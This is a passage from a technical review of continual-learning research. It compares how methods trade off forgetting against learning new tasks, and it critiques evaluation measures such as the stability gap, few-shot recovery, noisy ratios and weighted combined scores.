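| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 |
| Training on all data so far | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 |

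Five of the methods avoided the damage that fine-tuning did, but training on 500 more classes improved their features by at most one point. This did not show up in the usual measures. Kim and Han built a deliberately rigid system that froze its features after the first stage and then trained only the final layer. Its final accuracy was 60.5%, higher than that of every existing method except DER, which reached 63.8%.

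A network that has already seen 500 classes has less left to learn, and Kim and Han accept that this may explain part of the result. But training on all the data improved the features by 10.4 points from nearly the same starting point, so this can't be the whole explanation.

DER did much better on both counts by adding a complete new feature extractor at each stage and freezing the old ones. By the last stage, every picture passed through six extractors. Kim and Han then modified DER so that the extractors shared their lower layers, which change little during training. This cut the computation per picture by about 65%, improved the features by a further 1.5 points and raised final accuracy to 64.7%. Their version is better than DER in every respect they measured, though it still needs about twice the computation of a single extractor.

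Some methods for training language models also preserve old abilities without adding many new ones. In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 1.4 million instructions and compared its answers on five tests before and after. Their forgetting rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and their incremental learning rate is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the incremental learning rate minus the forgetting rate.

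The study that introduced CiMEO compared it with AdaLOMO and AdaRankGrad, two training methods designed to save computer memory. Models trained with those two methods forgot relatively little but had limited gains. CiMEO changes only the weights that seem most relevant to each kind of instruction. Average accuracy, which reflects both new correct answers and lost ones, rose from 26.9% before training to 28.0% with AdaLOMO, 33.8% with AdaRankGrad and 38.9% with CiMEO. When the weights were chosen at random instead, the model forgot very little on some tests, but its average accuracy fell to 26.0%, slightly below where it started.

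These averages may overstate CiMEO's gain. The original model scored 0.02% on CMMLU, a multiple-choice test, which is far below chance, so it was probably not giving its answers in the expected format. CiMEO's rise to 28.9% may therefore reflect a change of format more than new knowledge. Without CMMLU, CiMEO still has the highest average, but its gain falls from 12 points to 8. In addition, two of the other methods have identical scores on every test, which suggests a copying error.

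A larger difficulty is that Jiang and colleagues trained every method at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. Their results therefore don't show how each method's learning and forgetting vary with the rate. AdaLOMO might learn more, and forget more, at a higher rate. Its results confirm that low forgetting can accompany poor learning, but they don't show that AdaLOMO must learn poorly to forget little.

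### Losing plasticity without gaining stability

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a network with no protection for old tasks still loses plasticity if the sequence of tasks is long enough. Protecting old tasks therefore can't be the only cause of lost plasticity. The researchers paired up ImageNet classes to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses, and trained a network on 1,200 pictures for each task. Task difficulty stayed the same over time, so falling scores on new tasks meant the network was losing its ability to learn.

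The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Nothing in the training protected what they had learned on old tasks, so the networks had not given up plasticity in return for stability.

Dohare and colleagues ruled out forgetting as the cause with a test on CIFAR-100, in which they added five classes at a time and kept training the network on all the old ones. To allow for the growing number of classes, they compared it with a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. The network that learned in stages was ahead at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes and finished 5% behind. A network can lose plasticity even when the task never changes. A simulated ant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improved at walking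 for about 3 million steps, then got much worse and eventually failed in every attempt.

Many units (artificial neurons) in these networks had become inactive or duplicates of one another. The remedies that worked kept weights small or added randomness. One of them, L2 regularisation, penalises weights, as EWC does, but it pulls them towards zero, whereas EWC pulls them towards their old values. L2 regularisation let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, so a penalty on weights can preserve plasticity as well as restrict it.

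The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets the least-used units to random starting values. On CIFAR-100, resetting about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

In continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues reset the least-used units to limit damage to what the network had already learned. But the method measures use by recent activity, so it could reset a unit that the current task hardly uses but an old task needs. Their experiments concentrate on plasticity, and continued training on old classes hides any forgetting. Without a matching measure of stability, it is unclear whether the method improves the trade-off between stability and plasticity or only exchanges one for the other.

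The 2026 follow-up *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The researchers trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly its errors fell, and then discarded the copy.

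All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but larger ones took longer. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because the other languages helped. The delay grew less than proportionally with model size. The decline also occurred when the researchers mixed the languages together instead of presenting them in sequence. These models are tiny by current standards, and the fitted trend may not hold for much larger ones.

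### Does forgetting less help with later tasks?

Stability could even support plasticity, since a learner that has kept its old skills has more to build on. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, argue that earlier studies missed this because they scored a system only after it had trained on a new task under restrictions meant to protect old tasks. Those restrictions lower the score even if the system's existing knowledge is an excellent basis for the new task.

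Chen and colleagues instead tested the network just before it trained on each new task. They froze its features, trained a temporary final layer on a few pictures from each new class, and measured its accuracy. They compared the results with average forgetting for up to seven training methods on six image benchmarks.

Networks that forgot less usually did better on the next task. Of the 33 rank correlations between retention and transfer, 26 were above 0.5. The correlations were highest (0.86 to 0.92) when CIFAR-100 was divided into 20 tasks and lowest (0.16 to 0.62) when it was divided into five broader ones. The ranking also held when Chen and colleagues retrained the whole copy of the network instead of only its final layer.

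This is good evidence that retention and learning need not conflict, but weaker evidence that retention causes better learning. The two methods that tended to forget least, multitask training and a form of meta-learning called FOMAML, both had access to all the data from earlier tasks. On the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, networks starting from random weights lost an average of 3 points with FOMAML and 26 with plain fine-tuning. Repeated training on more varied data could have improved both their memory and their features. It also takes more storage and computation.

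Like the other measures of forward transfer, this one doesn't measure how well the network goes on to learn the task. A system could have excellent features and still have a low learning accuracy (LA) because of a strong penalty. The test with temporary training is more relevant for someone who plans to copy the model and adapt each copy freely, while LA is more relevant for a single system that must keep all its skills.

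### Comparing forgetting at equal performance

The most direct test of whether a curve can shift comes from language models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. The researchers used both methods to train a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can.

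Researchers trained dozens of models at different settings with each of two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They plotted performance on the new task against performance on unrelated older tasks, then compared the best combinations each method achieved. Older abilities hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, so the difference was not merely a result of learning less.

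Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changes the model's behaviour. They measured this with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and retrained models assign to different answers on the new task. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

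Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit experiment to test the explanation. The network had to classify digits as even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many sets of labels would give perfect accuracy. When they chose the set closest to the answers the network already tended to give, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning is therefore not essential to the better curve. Its advantage comes from starting with answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

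*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this account with a mathematical analysis of a simple linear model. Supervised examples can cause forgetting even when they are all correct, because the model also learns their arbitrary style, which can shift the boundaries between its answers on older tasks. In the analysis, reinforcement learning avoids this source of interference.

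How much a model retains may depend on the answers it trains on as well as how far training moves it. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two training runs that moved the model's behaviour almost equally far from the original, by 0.01093 and 0.01092. The supervised run retained 83% of its earlier performance, while a run in which the model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers retained 95%. The experiment was small and didn't measure distance with KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

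Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within the task being trained. As a model improves, the problems it can learn from change, and so do its answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by collecting successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using them for supervised training. One copy of the model was trained on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled.

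They used a pair of measures that separates learning from forgetting. Attained gain is the average rise from a model's initial score on each problem to its best score so far. Unrecovered loss is the average drop from that best score to the current one. The change in accuracy is the gain minus the loss. Shuffling had these effects, in percentage points:

| Problems and model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy |
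|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 | −5.4 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | −1.6 | −4.3 | +2.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 | −2.2 | −2.9 | +0.8 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 | −3.1 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 | −4.3 | −8.1 | +3.8 |
| Coding, Qwen3 | −3.4 | −4.5 | +1.1 |

Shuffling reduced both forgetting and learning in all six cases. This looks like a trade-off, although a favourable one in the four cases where accuracy rose. A reader who saw only final accuracy would conclude that shuffling sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and would miss this pattern.

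Part of the trade-off may come from how gain and loss are measured. Both depend on a model's best score on each problem, so a model whose scores swing up and down will tend to have a larger gain and a larger loss than one that improves steadily. Shen and colleagues found larger swings when the answers stayed in their original order.

A real training run can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't produced yet, but it can replay earlier successes. In the supervised experiments with ordered answers, replay reduced unrecovered loss in all six cases, but accuracy rose in only three. The formula for the change in accuracy implies that attained gain fell in all six. Adding replay to reinforcement learning itself reduced forgetting and left final accuracy about the same or higher.

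### A limit of methods and budgets

Gaining stability doesn't always require giving up plasticity, since better methods can improve both, and systems can also lose plasticity without becoming more stable. But for a given method and budget, protecting old tasks more strongly usually makes new ones harder to learn.

Limited capacity makes a conflict unavoidable at some point. Chen and colleagues note that a model must forget if it has less room than its tasks require, and in the one-weight example no training method could reduce both errors to zero. But the five class-incremental methods that learned so little were not held back by capacity. When Kim and Han trained a network of the same size on all the data together, its features were about 8 points better. Similarly, the network that Dohare and colleagues retrained from scratch was no larger than the one that had lost plasticity.

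Access to old data and computation explains more of the difference. Training on everything requires both, DER needed six feature extractors, and FOMAML used all the earlier data. Shenfeld and colleagues don't compare the methods using equal amounts of computation, and they describe reinforcement learning as computationally intensive, so its better curve may also depend on extra computation. A method that seems to avoid the trade-off between stability and plasticity can therefore be giving up efficiency instead.

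Extra resources aren't always necessary. Kim and Han improved on DER with about a third of its computation, and choosing better labels in the digit experiment reduced forgetting without a larger network. Systems that store new information outside their weights may also avoid some of the conflict. A developer who finds that a system has become more stable but less plastic should try other settings and methods before accepting the loss as inevitable.

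## How far can the measures themselves be trusted?

Every measure described so far can mislead. Evaluators may test too rarely to catch a failure, count a recoverable skill as lost, or mistake a harder test for forgetting. Extra measures can help with these problems, but they can't make up for an unrepresentative sequence of tasks or too few lifetimes, because every measure calculated from the same runs has the same weakness. When the data are noisy, adding measures also makes false passes more likely, since each one gives a system another chance to pass by luck.

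### Sharp drops between tests

Researchers usually test a system only when it finishes a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every weight update instead. They found that accuracy on old tasks often collapses as soon as training on a new task starts, then partly or fully recovers before the next scheduled test. They call this the stability gap, and they propose two measures of it:

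min-ACC = average over old tasks of the lowest accuracy at any test since the system learned the task

WC-ACC = accuracy on the current task / k + min-ACC × (k − 1) / k

Here k is the number of tasks so far. WC-ACC, or worst-case accuracy, sets a floor under final average accuracy (ACC).

In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. Its ACC was 32.9%, but its lowest scores were far worse, and they depended on how often the researchers tested it:

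| Weight updates between tests | min-ACC | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 7.1% |

Random guessing among 100 classes would be right 1% of the time, so the network's lowest accuracy on each old task, averaged across those tasks, was no better than chance. The table also shows that min-ACC values from papers with different testing intervals aren't comparable.

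ACC can barely show the problem. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits over three tasks, with the digits rotated further in each one. When the researchers increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, ACC fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to how continual learning methods protect old tasks. When a new task begins, a network with replay already does well on its stored examples, so they barely influence the first updates, and the new task dominates. The stored examples pull the weights back only after the network's errors on them have risen. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has the same weakness, because it is zero until the weights have moved.

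The imaginary one-weight network, whose error is w² on old task A and (1 − w)² on new task B, shows this on a small scale. Suppose the penalty is 6w² and each training step is again a tenth of the slope. The first step moves w from 0 to 0.20, exactly as it would without a penalty, and the error on A rises to 0.04. The penalty then pulls w back, and the error settles at 0.02. A test at the end would miss a peak twice as high. (Smaller steps would avoid the overshoot in this network.)

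Keeping more old data doesn't necessarily close the stability gap. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) let agents keep practising every earlier task while they learned new ones. Every task was to balance the same pole, but each gave the agent a different mixture of the four numbers describing its position and movement. They ran four algorithms 50 times each and tested them every 15 steps early in each task. The performance of all four dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered at least partly.

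For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along a straight line between the weights before and after training on a new task. Training took a different path between those weights, so the drop in first-task performance along the way wasn't necessary for learning the new task.

Language models can show the same pattern. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) reports a sharp early loss and partial recovery in a small Qwen3 model as it learned new question-answering examples.

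A temporary drop in performance on old tasks is harmless if developers train a copy and release only the finished version, but it could be dangerous in a car that learns while it drives. Evaluators using the DARPA battery would miss the drop because they test old tasks only between training blocks. They could catch it by testing more often and reporting the worst score. This takes a lot of computation, which De Lange and colleagues reduced by using only 1,000 test examples per task.

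### Skills that return after a few examples

Someone who hasn't spoken a language for years may struggle for an hour, then improve far faster than a beginner. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether neural networks that fail a test on an old task can recover in the same way.

They used six training methods, including replay, EWC and plain training with no protection against forgetting, on five sequences of 5 to 20 image-classification tasks. After each task, they saved a copy of the network and tested it on every task in the sequence, past and future. Before each test, they trained the copy for ten steps on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples of the task being tested (apparently per class). A sequence of 20 tasks therefore required 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests.

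With no examples, the unprotected network often scored near chance on old tasks. After seeing five, it recovered most of its lost accuracy and approached the accuracy of the replay methods. It improved much more on old tasks than on tasks it had never seen, so it was using old knowledge and not just learning quickly.

The tests on future tasks also showed differences in plasticity that did not appear in learning accuracy (LA), which was almost the same for every method. In the longer sequences, the further training with EWC went, the worse the networks did after ten examples of a future task.

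Inamdar and colleagues also propose a measure of how quickly a network adapts, called per-shot plasticity. They plot its error against the number of examples, rescale the errors so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and find the average height of the curve:

per-shot plasticity = area under the rescaled error curve / largest number of examples

Lower is better. If a network's error falls from 80% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 20% after 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, it scores 0.12. A network whose error falls steadily from 80% to 20% scores 0.50. (These values follow the paper's description. Its printed formula subtracts the lowest error only once, so it can give values above 1.)

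Rescaling removes the size of the improvement, so a network whose error fell only from 80% to 79% would also score 0.12 if its error followed the same pattern as the faster network's. Per-shot plasticity is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

By this measure, the unprotected network adapted fastest, and replay methods adapted more slowly despite their high accuracy. Inamdar and colleagues suggest that replay may be the wrong choice when few examples are available. But they sometimes used different learning rates for different methods in the adaptation steps. On one sequence of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, the rate was 0.2 for the unprotected network and EWC, 0.1 for standard replay and 0.03 for two other methods. The unprotected network and EWC adapted fastest to new tasks in that sequence, so their higher learning rate may explain part of their advantage.

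A recoverable skill is also less useful than a retained one. Each copy adapted to a single task, and the researchers didn't test how this affected its other skills. Recoverable skills may be enough for a system that can pause to practise on saved examples, but a drone that has to recognise an ambulance at first sight must also perform well with no examples. Few-shot scores are therefore useful alongside the usual tests but can't replace them.

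A network's outputs may offer an easier way to estimate what it has kept. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five stages and found that accuracy on old classes fell almost to zero within a few passes through the new data, while measures based on the network's confidence in the correct answer, or on that answer's rank, declined gradually. If the correct answer has dropped to second place for one class and 90th for another, accuracy is 0% on both, but the first class is probably easier to recover.

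### Tests that get harder

*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* uses a program that guesses at random to measure how much forgetting appears just because new classes make a test harder. Over five tasks of two classes each, its accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and finally 10%. Its average forgetting at the end is

(40 + 15 + 6.7 + 2.5) / 4 = 16 points

although it never learned anything that it could forget.

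The paper's remedy is to adjust average accuracy for the number of classes:

rescaled accuracy = average accuracy so far × classes so far / total classes

A random guesser's rescaled accuracy is 10% at every stage. If a learner averages 90% with two classes, 70% with four and 46% with all ten, its rescaled accuracy rises from 18% to 28% to 46%. It has gone from handling the equivalent of 1.8 classes to 4.6, even though its ordinary accuracy fell.

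This adjustment can show when a system stops accumulating knowledge. On 200 classes of photographs divided into 100 tasks, ordinary accuracy fell throughout training for every method. Rescaled accuracy for replay rose until about task 65 and then levelled off, so the network was then losing as much knowledge as it gained. GDumb, a simple method that trains only on a balanced store of examples, levelled off at about task 25.

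The paper's similar adjustment to average forgetting is less useful. It multiplies forgetting at each stage by a factor, which makes different stages of a run easier to compare. But the factor reaches 1 after the last task, so the bias remains in the final score and the guesser still appears to forget 16 points.

*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) describes an approach that does remove it, by keeping the set of possible answers the same. Evaluators test the system on all the classes it has learned so far, then later repeat the test with only those classes as options. The guesser would score 50% on the first two classes both times, so its forgetting would be zero.

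But a restricted test can hide a problem. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, then wolves from foxes, and afterwards mistakes dogs for wolves. Its users get wrong answers even though it has forgotten nothing, because it never learned to tell dogs from wolves. The restricted test measures how much the network has forgotten, but the full test is needed to measure how well it works.

### The choice of tasks and environment

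Scores also depend on the order of the tasks and the world in which a system learns them. Baker and colleagues tested three of the DARPA systems under contrasting conditions:

| System and conditions | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, one long block per task | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Driving, shorter interleaved blocks | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
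| StarCraft, six tasks in long blocks | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| StarCraft, two tasks alternating | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |
| Exploration, L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exploration, Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |

They write that all five of the driving system's scores were lower when tasks were interleaved, but their table shows that forward transfer (FT) was higher. Among the other four, only the drop in relative performance (RP) is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.038), and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing five measures. The evidence that interleaving harmed this system is therefore weak.

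The StarCraft results are clearer. The system's average RP was above the threshold of 1 with long blocks and below it with alternating tasks, and the difference is several times its uncertainty. A verdict on this system depends on which test the evaluators choose. (The alternating tests also used only two tasks at a time, so task order may not be the only cause.)

The exploration system used the same algorithm for the same tasks in two simulated worlds, L2Explorer and Roundworld. Roundworld had simpler objects and images. Performance maintenance (PM) was −4 in L2Explorer and 15 in Roundworld, and relative performance (RP) was 1.2 in L2Explorer and 5 in Roundworld. Both measures varied widely between lifetimes, but the published test statistics imply about a dozen lifetimes in each world, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. RP divides the system's performance by that of a single-task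 expert, but this evidently doesn't remove the effect of the environment.

New and colleagues recommend publishing every score with a description of the scenario that produced it, partly to prevent unfair comparisons. They also warn that a badly designed scenario can produce meaningless scores.

Rivera, Ashcraft and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Properties of Lifelong Learning Systems*, tried to separate an algorithm's properties from those of its tasks. Their method, CLAMP, assumes that each task has a fixed difficulty, d, and that training on one task affects another by a fixed amount, A, between −1 and 1. It also gives each algorithm three fixed properties. Retention, h, runs from 0 to 1, while γ and λ describe how well the algorithm turns training on one task into experience on another. Each training block changes the system's experience of every task:

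new experience = h × old experience + A × (γ + λ × performance on the task in training)

performance = 2 / (1 + e^(−experience / d)) − 1

CLAMP searches for the values that best reproduce the scores of several algorithms on the same tasks. If other tasks neither help nor hurt, an algorithm with an h of 0.9 keeps 59% of its experience of a task after five blocks on other tasks, while one with an h of 0.44 keeps less than 2%.

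On artificial data with known properties, CLAMP recovered h almost exactly. It was less accurate for A, with a typical error of about 0.35. It also reproduced real scores closely, but a close fit doesn't prove that the properties belong to the algorithm. If they do, h should stay about the same when the tasks change:

| Method | h on handwritten digits | h on CIFAR-100 | h on Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
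| Online EWC | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EWC | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Penalty on all weight changes | 0.53 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Memory-aware synapses | 0.91 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Replay with a small store | 0.89 | 0.84 | not tested |

The estimates are fairly stable for replay and memory-aware synapses, another weight penalty. For online EWC, a version of EWC that keeps a running summary of past tasks, the estimates range from a loss of more than half its experience at each step to no loss. The tests also differed in more than their data. For example, the CIFAR-100 networks were given the task's identity, unlike the digit networks.

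Across eight methods, the rankings on γ for digits and CIFAR-100 have a correlation of only about 0.52, which could easily be chance, although Rivera and colleagues see broad agreement between them. CLAMP's scores therefore can't yet replace testing in several environments and task orders and reporting each result separately.

### Noisy scores

Ratios of scores near zero magnify small random changes, so Baker and colleagues offer the contrast, (after − before) / (after + before), as an alternative. If neither score is negative, the contrast stays between −1 and 1. But any rise from zero, however small, gives a contrast of 1.

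Noise also pushes the average of several ratios upwards. Suppose a score is equally likely to be 1 or 2 at any test, and training on another task has no effect. The four possible ratios are 1, 2, 0.5 and 1, which average 1.125, above the threshold for transfer even though nothing has transferred. The four contrasts average zero. Because Baker and colleagues published ratios, noise may have helped some of the DARPA systems meet the thresholds for FT and backward transfer (BT).

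New and colleagues recommend smoothing the scores, limiting extreme values to the 10th and 90th percentiles, and rescaling the results to run from 1 to 101. Starting the scale at 1 prevents division by zero, but the ratio then depends on an arbitrary starting point. A score that rises from the bottom of the scale to a tenth of the way up goes from 1 to 11, a ratio of 11. On a scale from 10 to 110, the same rise gives a ratio of 2. The drone and driving systems' FT values of around 10 may partly reflect this choice. Limiting extreme scores can also hide a rare but severe failure.

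Running more lifetimes reduces the uncertainty in an average. Baker and colleagues' minimum of 11 comes from this calculation:

lifetimes needed = 10.5 × (standard deviation / acceptable error)²

Limiting the error to half a standard deviation, instead of a whole one, takes about 42 lifetimes, and limiting it to a quarter takes 168. The final version of the Pennsylvania team's search robot had an average PM of 4.4 with a standard deviation of 11.3, so it would take about 70 lifetimes to reliably distinguish a true average of 4.4 from zero. Comparing two systems to the same precision takes twice as many lifetimes for each system.

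When there are extreme outliers, Baker and colleagues suggest counting how many lifetimes exceed the threshold, so that a few huge values can't make a system pass.

### Why the recovery measure failed

The DARPA programme's attempt to measure recovery also failed because of noise. The evaluators designed a measure called Performance Recovery to test whether a system regains a skill faster each time it returns to an old task. At each return, they counted the experiences the system needed to get back to its earlier score. They then fitted a line to these counts and reversed the sign of its slope, so a positive value meant that recovery was speeding up.

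If a system needs 400, 300 and then 200 experiences to get back to its earlier score, its Performance Recovery is 100. Some systems never got back to that score, and the rule then set the recovery time to one more than the length of the training block. If the third recovery fails in a block of 1,000 experiences, the times become 400, 300 and 1,001, and Performance Recovery drops to about −300, even if the system finished just short of its target.

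The recovery target is also uncertain, because a few lucky scores at the end of one block can set a level that the system doesn't reach again. A trend in recovery times combines the errors from every target and every count. The measure also needs each task to be repeated many times, which makes lifetimes longer. New and colleagues concluded that the measure had "high variability and limited utility", and Baker and colleagues left it out of the battery, although they hope to reformulate it.

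Performance Recovery counts the experiences a system needs to reach a fixed score, so it has no natural value when the system falls short. Few-shot tests suggest one way to avoid this problem. Inamdar and colleagues fix the number of examples and measure the score, which always gives a result. Evaluators could repeat the same test each time a system returned to a task and check whether its score after ten examples was improving. They would still need enough lifetimes to tell a real improvement from noise.

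## Can the measures be combined into one score?

A company choosing between a lifelong learning system that forgets less and one that learns faster must decide how much forgetting it will accept in return for faster learning, even if nobody writes that decision down. A weighted score expresses the decision in numbers, so other people can check it and try different weights.

*Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices* (2022) argues for a single score when choosing learners for devices with little memory and computing power, since a ranking by accuracy alone wouldn't favour the one that uses fewer resources when two learners are equally accurate.

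Single scores are also hard to avoid. Final average accuracy (ACC) already combines learning accuracy (LA) and backward transfer (BWT) with weights fixed by its formula. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of image classification methods, compares them mainly by average accuracy because it found the forgetting measure misleading when a system has to choose among all the classes seen so far. An explicit combined score at least lets readers see the weights.

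### A weighted sum of seven criteria

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed the best-known explicit score for lifelong learning. They borrowed the idea from multi-attribute value theory, a method for choosing between options that differ in several respects. Each criterion runs from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the weights add up to 1:

score = w₁ × criterion 1 + w₂ × criterion 2 + … + w₇ × criterion 7

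Three of the criteria are their measures of model size, stored samples and computation. The others are:

- Accuracy, averaged over every test on tasks learned so far.
- Remembering, which is 1 minus the average loss on old tasks.
- Positive backward transfer, which is the average gain on old tasks, or 0 if there was a loss.
- Forward transfer, which is the average accuracy on tasks the system hasn't trained on yet.

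These are their results for five methods on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. The last column gives all seven criteria the same weight.

| Method | Accuracy | Remembering | Positive backward transfer | Forward transfer | Model size | Stored samples | Computation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 0.528 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.443 | 0.577 |
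| Plain fine-tuning | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.449 | 0.514 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.513 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 0.594 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.489 |
| Synaptic Intelligence (SI) | 0.580 | 0.962 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.361 | 0.486 |

Plain fine-tuning is the least accurate method and forgets by far the most, yet it comes second, ahead of retraining and EWC. Its lead over retraining is only 0.0012, less than the typical variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Even a tie is odd, since retraining is almost twice as accurate.

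Giving all seven criteria equal weight still favors some aspects of performance over others. Three of the criteria measure resource use, so it gets 43% of the total weight. Scores also vary more on some criteria than on others. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.60 on model size and 0.34 on accuracy, so model size has almost twice as much influence on the ranking as accuracy.

Forward transfer is 0.1 for every method, which is about what guessing among a task's ten classes would give. It therefore adds the same amount to every score, whatever its weight, and doesn't affect the ranking.

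A network that learns nothing would score higher than all five methods. Suppose it makes one pass through each task's data and guesses correctly 10% of the time. It would get 0.1 for accuracy and forward transfer, 0 for positive backward transfer, and a perfect 1 for remembering and all three measures of cost. Its score would be 4.2 / 7, or 0.60.

### How the weights change the ranking

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried two other weightings, meant to reflect roughly what researchers had been valuing most. Both give 40% of the weight to accuracy. One then favours positive backward transfer, and the other favours low storage and computation, so they appear here as the "transfer" and "economy" weightings. The paper lists the weights in a different order from the results, which makes it easy to apply them to the wrong criteria. Matched up correctly, they are:

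| Criterion | Equal | Transfer | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.143 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remembering | 0.143 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Positive backward transfer | 0.143 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Forward transfer | 0.143 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model size | 0.143 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Stored samples | 0.143 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Computation | 0.143 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Applying them to the same results gives these scores, with each method's rank in brackets:

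| Method | Equal | Transfer | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 0.577 (1) | 0.509 (2) | 0.603 (1) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.514 (2) | 0.436 (5) | 0.531 (5) |
| Retraining | 0.513 (3) | 0.527 (1) | 0.537 (4) |
| EWC | 0.489 (4) | 0.467 (3) | 0.582 (2) |
| SI | 0.486 (5) | 0.461 (4) | 0.577 (3) |

Changing the weights moves retraining from third to first to fourth and drops fine-tuning from second to last, although the measurements stay the same. The ranking is so sensitive to the weights because accuracy and computation put the five methods in opposite orders. Starting from equal weights, retraining overtakes LwF once accuracy gets more than about 35% of the total, with the rest split equally among the other criteria.

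Some conclusions do hold up. LwF is first or second every time, and EWC always finishes slightly ahead of SI.

The paper's published scores for the transfer weighting don't match the ones above. They use the weights in a table caption, which differ from those in the text: remembering gets 0.15 instead of 0.05, stored samples 0.20 instead of 0.10, positive backward transfer 0.05 instead of 0.20, and model size 0.05 instead of 0.10. With the caption's weights, LwF comes first (0.655), followed by EWC (0.645), SI (0.637), retraining (0.622) and fine-tuning (0.553). An apparent slip in four weights moves retraining from first place to fourth. Readers can discover this only because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published every criterion separately.

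### Ratios and harmonic means

Other scores divide accuracy by cost. *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* (2023) uses a version of NetScore:

NetScore = s × log [accuracy^α / (parameters^β × updates^γ × memory^ζ)]

The exponents act as weights, and s only sets the scale. The embedded-devices paper sets α to 2 to give accuracy more weight. *How green is continual learning, really?* (2024) replaces the separate measures of resource use with the energy used in a whole experiment.

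A ratio lets low resource use make up for poor performance. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5, and two systems differ only in accuracy and size. A system with 40% accuracy and 1 million parameters gets the same score as one with 80% accuracy and 16 million. If α is 1, the less accurate system scores higher.

The harmonic mean is less forgiving. It combines plasticity, P, and stability, S:

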